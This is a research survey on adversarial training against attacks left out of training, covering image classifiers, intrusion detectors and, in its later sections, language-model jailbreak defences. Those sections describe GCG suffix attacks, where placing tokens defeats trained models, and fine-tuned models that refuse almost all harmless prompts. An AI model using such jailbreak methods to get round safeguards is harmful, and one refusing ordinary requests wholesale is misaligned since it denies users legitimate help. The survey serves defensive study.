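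The radius input also brings back the problem of choosing a branch. With the input set to 0, a TCN has 93.85% accuracy on clean images but only 11.68% under a PGD attack at 8/255. If the operator always sets it to 8/255, without knowing each attack's radius, accuracy is 87.44% on clean images and 45.16% under the same attack. Against attacks at 4/255, this fixed setting gives 69.80%, compared with 66.36% for the correct setting. Knowing the true radius therefore mostly helps with clean images. Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown radius to future work.

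A simpler option is to draw the training radii at random and leave out the extra input. A ResNet-18 trained that way scored 87.59% on clean images and 39.21% under PGD at 8/255. Including the input increases the parameter count by only 4.6% and adds almost no computation at inference.

### Training on changes that look small

Joint training protects against the attack types on the developers' list. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training to cover any change that people would barely notice. It replaces the norm with LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception. To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a trained network, scales the outputs of its convolutional layers for their size, and takes the ℓ2 length of the difference. Bending a picture slightly can change many pixels greatly and still leave these outputs similar.

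Perceptual training did better than joint training on the attacks it was meant to generalise to, none of which it had used in training. Lin and colleagues list Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all the attack types and one trained perceptually. The jointly trained network scored 25.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, 30.5% under ℓ2 attacks and 40.0% under bending. The perceptually trained network scored 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4%. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.4% compared with 84.0%.

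Dai and colleagues object that these attacks are not truly unforeseen, because the LPIPS set already contains a large portion of them. Developers also have to choose the set's radius. A version that measures LPIPS with the older network AlexNet reached 86.6% clean accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but only 5.8% under bending. Doubling the radius raised accuracy under bending to 64.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

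Perceptual training also does not make a network robust to the perturbation set it was trained on. The LPA attack searches the LPIPS set more thoroughly than the fast attack used in training. It cut accuracy to 9.8% on the network trained at radius 1, even though LPA was limited to a radius of 0.5.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban doubt that LPIPS is what makes the method work. The fast training attack doesn't use a hard limit on the size of the change. It subtracts a penalty for size from the loss it maximises. They kept the penalty but replaced LPIPS with the ordinary ℓ2 length:

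max_δ L(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂

With a fixed λ, the attack makes large changes to images that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and hardly changes images that are already misclassified. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each method tuned to a clean accuracy of about 80%. The last column averages seven tests left out of training, including the three shown.

| Training | Bending | Recolouring | JPEG | Mean of seven |
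|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 16.17% | 58.94% | 38.57% | 40.84% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 19.73% | 53.57% | 60.14% | 47.72% |
| Multi steepest descent, three norms | 14.86% | 55.34% | 53.86% | 46.91% |
| Perceptual (LPIPS) | 45.31% | 66.45% | 48.16% | 49.44% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 41.57% | 69.14% | 61.37% | 55.37% |

Both penalty methods helped against bending, but training on three norms did not. The ℓ2 penalty had the best average even when the two tests that use random noise and blur instead of an attack are excluded. Part of its advantage may come from adjusting the size of the change to suit each image. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban used smaller radii in ordinary ℓ∞ training for images the network was unsure about, the average rose from 40.84% to 44.52%, but the same adjustment added less than a percentage point to ℓ2 training.

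LPIPS may also be flawed because its internal layers respond mainly to the object in the picture, so an attack based on it puts relatively more of its change into the background than an ℓ2 attack does. The ℓ2 penalty also needs less computation, as its five steps take about half the computation of a ten-step PGD attack, while perceptual training uses ten steps that each take about 1.2 times as long. But neither method withstands LPA, which reduced accuracy to 5.14% for the perceptually trained network and 1.50% for the ℓ2-penalty network.

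### Keeping the features steady

Dai and colleagues turned their bound on unforeseen attacks into a training method. The bound depends on variation, the distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image. Their method, variation regularisation, adds this distance to the adversarial training loss:

max_{x′ ∈ S} L(f(x′), y) + λ · max_{x′, x″ ∈ S} ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

PGD estimates the second term by searching for two altered versions of an image whose features are as far apart as possible. In the main experiments, h is the network's raw class scores. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to label every altered version correctly. The extra term also trains it to give them all similar scores, in the hope that the scores will stay steady under attacks outside S.

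The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the bending column, the attacker can choose between bending and the attack used in training. In the last column, the attacker can also use recolouring, ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255 and ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.

| Training attack | Extra term | Clean | Training attack only | With bending | With all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
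| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The method improves robustness without any information about the new attacks, but an attacker who can choose the attack type still fools the better of these networks on about seven images out of eight. The ℓ∞-trained network also loses ten points of clean accuracy. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy against all attack types rose from 2.42% to 3.48% and clean accuracy fell by six points.

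Combining the extra term with perceptual training worked better. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, adding the term raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% against the union of ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, bending and recolouring. Accuracy under LPA rose from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy was 85.1%, 1.5 points lower than without the term, and accuracy fell by about seven points under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks individually. The jointly trained ResNet-50, which had trained on the attacks in the test, scored 25.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, so it cannot have done much better than 24.9% against the union.

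### Refusing to classify

A network that can decline to answer may not need to classify every attacked image correctly. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, trains the network to become less confident as an attack moves an image further from the original. At inference, the system rejects any image whose top class has a probability below a threshold. For example, if an attack makes the network label a horse as a dog with a probability of 0.6, a system with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the image.

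This could help with unseen attacks because low confidence may carry over to them more easily than correct classification. A network trained to give low confidence at a radius of 8/255 may well still do so at 16/255, where it would be unlikely to classify the input correctly. Dai and colleagues describe the method as a way to extend ℓ∞ training to stronger attacks, including those that make larger changes to the input.

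An adaptive attacker would search for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so a fair test has to use attacks that maximise confidence as well as error. Tramèr's theorem on detection also applies, so very strong results for rejection under unseen norms are as suspect as very strong results for classification.

Rejection also has drawbacks that accuracy figures may not reflect. Some clean images fall below the threshold and are rejected, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can succeed by getting images rejected.

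### Redrawing the image

Purification is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the classifier. The system adds noise to the image or blanks out patches, and a generative model trained on ordinary pictures redraws it. In principle, the defender doesn't need to know the attack type, since the model only has to produce a normal-looking picture with the same content.

Lin and colleagues' method, AToP, usually adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 14, eight times that of the largest possible ℓ∞ change at 8/255, so it can mask the attack, but it also obscures some of the picture. With an unmodified purifier, a ResNet-18 had 84.18% clean accuracy when the system added noise and blanked out patches, compared with 93.36% when it only blanked out patches.

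AToP reduces this loss by training the purifier on attacked images. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the purifier learns to produce images that resemble the originals and that the classifier labels correctly. This raised clean accuracy with noise and patches to 90.04%.

Lin and colleagues tested AToP against three attacks, none of which they used to train the purifier. They fine-tuned it on FGSM, so the ℓ∞ test changes only the attack algorithm, while the ℓ2 and bending tests change the perturbation set. DiffPure, an earlier method, purifies images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The first row gives the best result of three separate ResNet-50s, each trained on the attack in its column.

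| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, radius 1 | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the tested type | 85.0% to 86.8% | 49.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Purification beats networks trained on the same attack used to test them, if the results are taken at face value, but purifiers are unusually hard to test. Their random noise changes the gradient from run to run, and the redrawing step can make the gradient misleading. In some of the tests, Lin and colleagues treated the purifier as if it passed the gradient through unchanged.

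Some of their results suggest that the attacks were too weak, because longer attacks did less damage. On ImageNette, the version with only blank patches scored 40.62% under one-step FGSM, 45.31% under ten-step PGD and 47.07% under 1,000-step PGD.

In 2023, Lee and Kim questioned how researchers were testing diffusion purifiers and recommended PGD attacks that average the gradient over many random runs. Lin and colleagues followed this guidance in a separate test on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. With 20 steps, AToP scored 68.75% when it used noise and patches, but 22.46% with patches alone. A third version, which redraws every pixel by covering the image with four masks in turn, scored 41.60%. The main version, with noise and patches, resisted the attack fairly well, though the attack may still rely on approximate gradients. The large differences between versions show that the results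 depend heavily on how the image is damaged before redrawing.

Every image must also pass through the generative model at inference, which adds computation that adversarial training does not. During training, generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model, compared with 62 seconds with the simpler generator that AToP uses.

### Updating a network after a new attack appears

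Developers can also retrain the network as new attacks appear. They then don't have to predict the attack type before the first training run, but they do have to recognise it later. They also need a working copy of the attack algorithm, not just a few captured images, because adversarial training generates fresh examples against the network as it changes. The new attack keeps working until the updated network is ready.

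Training from scratch on a growing list of attacks takes more and more computation, since each new type means running another attack on every image. Fine-tuning an already robust network, as Croce and Hein did to add resistance to other norms, is more practical. The old attacks should stay in the training mix, because a network trained only on bending scores 0.1% under ℓ∞ attacks, so fine-tuning on bending alone could undo much of the network's existing protection. Even with all the types in the mix, the conflicts between them remain, and each addition may lower accuracy elsewhere.

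A purifier is easier to update because the classifier can stay as it is. This matters in a hospital, for example, where replacing a diagnostic network might mean repeating its validation. Staff would still have to check that the new purifier does not remove signs of disease. A system with separate branches can add a branch for the new attack, but its router must then be trained to recognise that attack too.

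## Does the same limit appear in language models and intrusion detection?

As in image classification, adversarial training can fail against unfamiliar attacks on language models and on network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic. In both fields, protection sometimes carries over well to attacks left out of training and sometimes hardly at all.

An intrusion detector reads a list of numbers about each connection, such as its duration and how many bytes it carried, and labels the connection normal or malicious. An attacker adjusts malicious traffic until the detector labels it normal. Researchers in this field use "attack" for both the malicious traffic and the adjustment, but here it means only the adjustment.

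### Eight attacks in both training and testing

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) compared 15 detectors on about 6.3 million traffic records, 18% of them malicious. Alatawi used eight attack algorithms to alter malicious records to fool one neural network, then tested how often the altered records also fooled the other detectors.

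On average, the attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary detectors and 25% of the time after adversarial training. The paper reports this as a reduction of 44.46%, but it is about 55%. The benefit varied greatly between attacks. The table gives success rates for three of them, including CW∞, an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

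| Attack | Ensemble, ordinary training | Single detectors, adversarial training | Ensemble, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| FGSM | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| CW∞ | 9% | 39% | 0% |

CW∞ succeeded more often against the adversarially trained detectors than against an ordinary ensemble. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, still succeeded 44% of the time after adversarial training. It was the only attack that worked on the adversarially trained ensemble, where it succeeded 27% of the time.

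All eight algorithms were also in the training data, so these differences show that a detector can remain vulnerable to an attack it has trained on, but not how it would handle an unseen one. The true attack success rates may also be higher, because Alatawi made the training examples only once, against the original neural network, and did not test attacks built against the retrained detectors.

Alatawi also trained a classifier that correctly identified the algorithm behind each altered record 97% of the time. Like the routers for images, it covers only attacks the developers thought of, so it would mislabel records altered by any algorithm other than the eight it was trained on.

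### Intrusion detectors and attacks left out of training

*CARE* (2024) reports the defence success rate, the share of altered samples that fail to fool the detector, for attacks not used in training. On CICIDS2017, a network traffic dataset, training on FGSM alone gave a rate of about 98% against every attack tested except JSMA, which changes only a few influential features.

This failure resembles the mismatch between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on images. FGSM could change each of the 80 features by up to 0.05, while JSMA had an ℓ1 limit of 1 and could concentrate its changes on a few features. But the FGSM-trained detector resisted two other attacks with the same ℓ1 limit, so the difference in norm can't be the whole explanation. Those two attacks do not use gradients and may have been worse at finding harmful changes.

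Adding JSMA to the training mix did not necessarily help. The table shows defence success rates for detectors trained on six attacks at once, using the average loss, the worst-case loss, or weights tuned to protect best against all six together. Bodmas is a collection of malware, and the boundary attack is one of the two that do not use gradients.

| Data and attack | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Tuned weights |
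|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, FGSM | 98.45% | 98.71% | 98.71% |
| CICIDS2017, JSMA | 4.91% | 3.88% | 98.19% |
| CICIDS2017, boundary attack | 98.45% | 98.19% | 98.71% |
| Bodmas, FGSM | 14.71% | 88.59% | 90.99% |
| Bodmas, JSMA | 32.13% | 27.03% | 99.1% |
| Bodmas, boundary attack | 98.2% | 0.6% | 98.2% |

Tuned weights worked against all the attacks, so defending against one did not have to weaken the defence against another. The other two methods failed because they balanced the attacks badly. But developers can only tune the weights for attacks they know about.

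In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), robustness apparently transferred perfectly between attacks on detectors for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The detectors were trained against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 12, which ignores the rules that real traffic must obey. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. They were then tested against FENCE, which follows these rules. On the Neris botnet, FENCE reduced an ordinary detector's accuracy to 0%, but the PGD-trained detector scored 100%. PGD training also gave 100% accuracy on the other two botnets.

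Perturbation sets can explain this. Under the same ℓ2 limit, PGD can make every change that FENCE can, so FENCE is a foreseen attack as Dai and colleagues define the term. However, the test used only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything as malicious would also score 100%. The AUROC, the paper's measure of normal performance, hardly changed, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector raises at the threshold it uses.

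In a test with more varied attacks, PGD training lowered accuracy across all the attacks by 0.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary ensemble. The test, reported in *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), included two attacks that inject or reshape traffic so that its overall statistics change. The paper's own system was 4.5 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one. It predicts whether an attack is gradient-based or shifts the statistics, then gives more weight to the models that handle that category best. It put all seven attacks in the right category, but Olukola and Rahimi had tuned it on most of the same attacks.

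A detector that resists altered versions of known malicious traffic may still miss new kinds. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested this on four detectors that had not been adversarially trained, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal traffic. To test detection of new kinds, Zaro retrained the detectors six times, leaving out one family of malicious traffic each time, and measured how much of the missing family they caught.

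| Detector | Known families, strongest alteration tested | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Detection depended on how similar the attack family left out of training was to the others. All four detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service flood even when these were left out, probably because ordinary denial-of-service traffic was still in the training data. Only the random forest caught more than 5% of password-guessing traffic when that was left out.

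### What replaces the norm ball in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change a token by 3% the way they could change a pixel value. The attacks discussed here are mostly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

One replacement for the norm ball is a family of prompts, such as every prompt an attacker can make by adding a ten-token suffix to a request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ such suffixes. Suffix length plays a role similar to the ball's radius. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If so, doubling the length used in training would quadruple the length the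 model can resist. Developers would then not need to know the attacker's exact suffix length, but they would still be assuming that the attack is a suffix.

Searching through token sequences during training is slow. Latent adversarial training instead makes small changes to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from the prompt. These numbers are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for one version:

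min_θ max_δ [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

Here f is the part of the model before the change δ, and g is the part after it. The harmless answer is y and the harmful one is ỹ. The attack looks for a δ that makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training adjusts the weights to reverse this. Suppose the loss is 0.5 for the harmless answer and 3.0 for the harmful one, so the first minus the second is −2.5. If the attack changes the losses to 2.0 and 1.0, the difference rises to 1.0, and the next weight update lowers it. In this version, PGD takes 16 steps and changes the activations at four points in the model.

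*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes a variant for cases where developers can't predict the harmful output. The attack only pushes the model away from the desired answer, so training doesn't need an example of a bad one. Developers still have to choose which layers to perturb and by how much.

Most points in the ball of activations probably correspond to no actual prompt, and some adversarial prompts may produce activations outside the ball. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the method can still help. It analyses changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. It derives a bound on the harm from adversarial prompts, and the bound gets tighter as the radius used in training grows. It also reports that an improved version of the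 method balanced robustness and usefulness better on six language models under six jailbreak attacks.

### Language models and attacks left out of training

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, the 2022 paper on botnets, also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, as a text classifier. One training attack, DeepWordBug, swaps characters inside words, and another, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The table shows the paper's reported accuracy under TextFooler.

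| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News articles | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Training on character swaps helped a little against synonyms, and training for up to four times as long did not close the gap. Protection carried over much better between TextFooler and PWWS, two attacks that choose synonyms differently. On film reviews, training on TextFooler raised accuracy under PWWS from 12.22% to 27.51%. As with images, a new algorithm that made the same kind of change did less damage than an attack that made a new kind of change.

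Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of model size by adversarially training classifiers from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The training attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a ten-token suffix. In each round, they used GCG to attack the current model on 200 more examples. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds.

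They then changed the attack in three ways:

- BEAST, a weaker algorithm that builds a 25-token suffix without gradients, was also much less successful after GCG training. This held for models of every size.
- When GCG placed its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on a spam-detection task. Small models improved more slowly or stopped improving.
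- When GCG placed its tokens at the start of the text, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size. Howe and colleagues ran this expensive test only once per model.

The last two tests used the same algorithm but changed where it could put its tokens, which changed the set of allowed prompts. Larger models were more robust when this set changed slightly, but size did not help when it changed a lot. The experiments did not include today's largest models, so a bigger model might still learn to resist tokens at the start of the prompt.

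Training on a weak attack again gave little protection against a strong one. Training small models on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against them only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less.

The method that transfers best trains on fixed prompts instead of generating new attacks as the model learns. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. It was trained on 60 harmless prompts and 60 harmful ones, which included plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG prompts. The test had 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were not used in training. The table also shows ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same number of prompts.

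| Model | Harmful prompts rejected, no defence | Rejected, AttentionSwitch | Harmless prompts answered, AttentionSwitch | Rejected, full fine-tuning | Harmless prompts answered, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 87.47% | 99.43% | 97.80% | 97.12% | 10.40% |
| DeepSeek | 61.70% | 98.53% | 96.40% | 99.76% | 13.40% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.22% | 97.35% | 97.00% | 99.57% | 10.80% |
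| Vicuna | 77.83% | 100.00% | 93.60% | 98.96% | 23.60% |

The protection must have extended to the new attacks. If each kind of attack supplied the same number of prompts, OpenChat rejected at least 96% of those from the six unseen kinds, even if it rejected every prompt from the three it had seen. Fully fine-tuned models rejected nearly as many harmful prompts or more, but mostly because they refused almost everything.

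Training against known attacks may transfer better to new ones for jailbreaks than for image attacks, because different jailbreaks often disguise the same kind of request. A model that learns to recognise the request does not have to recognise each disguise. Still, an attacker who searches for new prompts against the defended model might succeed more often than this fixed set did.

### Normalisation without branches

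The choice between a clean and a robust batch normalisation branch does not normally arise in language models, because transformers usually use layer normalisation or root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation. Both rescale each token's values using only those values, so there are no stored averages from clean or attacked training data to choose between. With RMS normalisation, for example, the values 1 and 7 have a mean square of 25 and a root mean square of 5, so they become 0.2 and 1.4 before the layer applies its learned scale.

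Developers could still create two modes by duplicating other parameters, as Rebuffi and colleagues did with the classification token of a vision transformer, but they would then have to choose a mode for each prompt. Latent adversarial training avoids this choice by producing a single set of weights that is used for all prompts. AttentionSwitch adapts to the prompt, but it calculates the strength of each selected head from the model's own activations, so nobody has to identify the attack first.

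Most of the intrusion detectors have no branches to choose between either. Random forests and other tree-based models have no normalisation layers, and the neural network that Alatawi attacked has no batch normalisation. The systems that identify the attack type use a separate classifier or a threshold.
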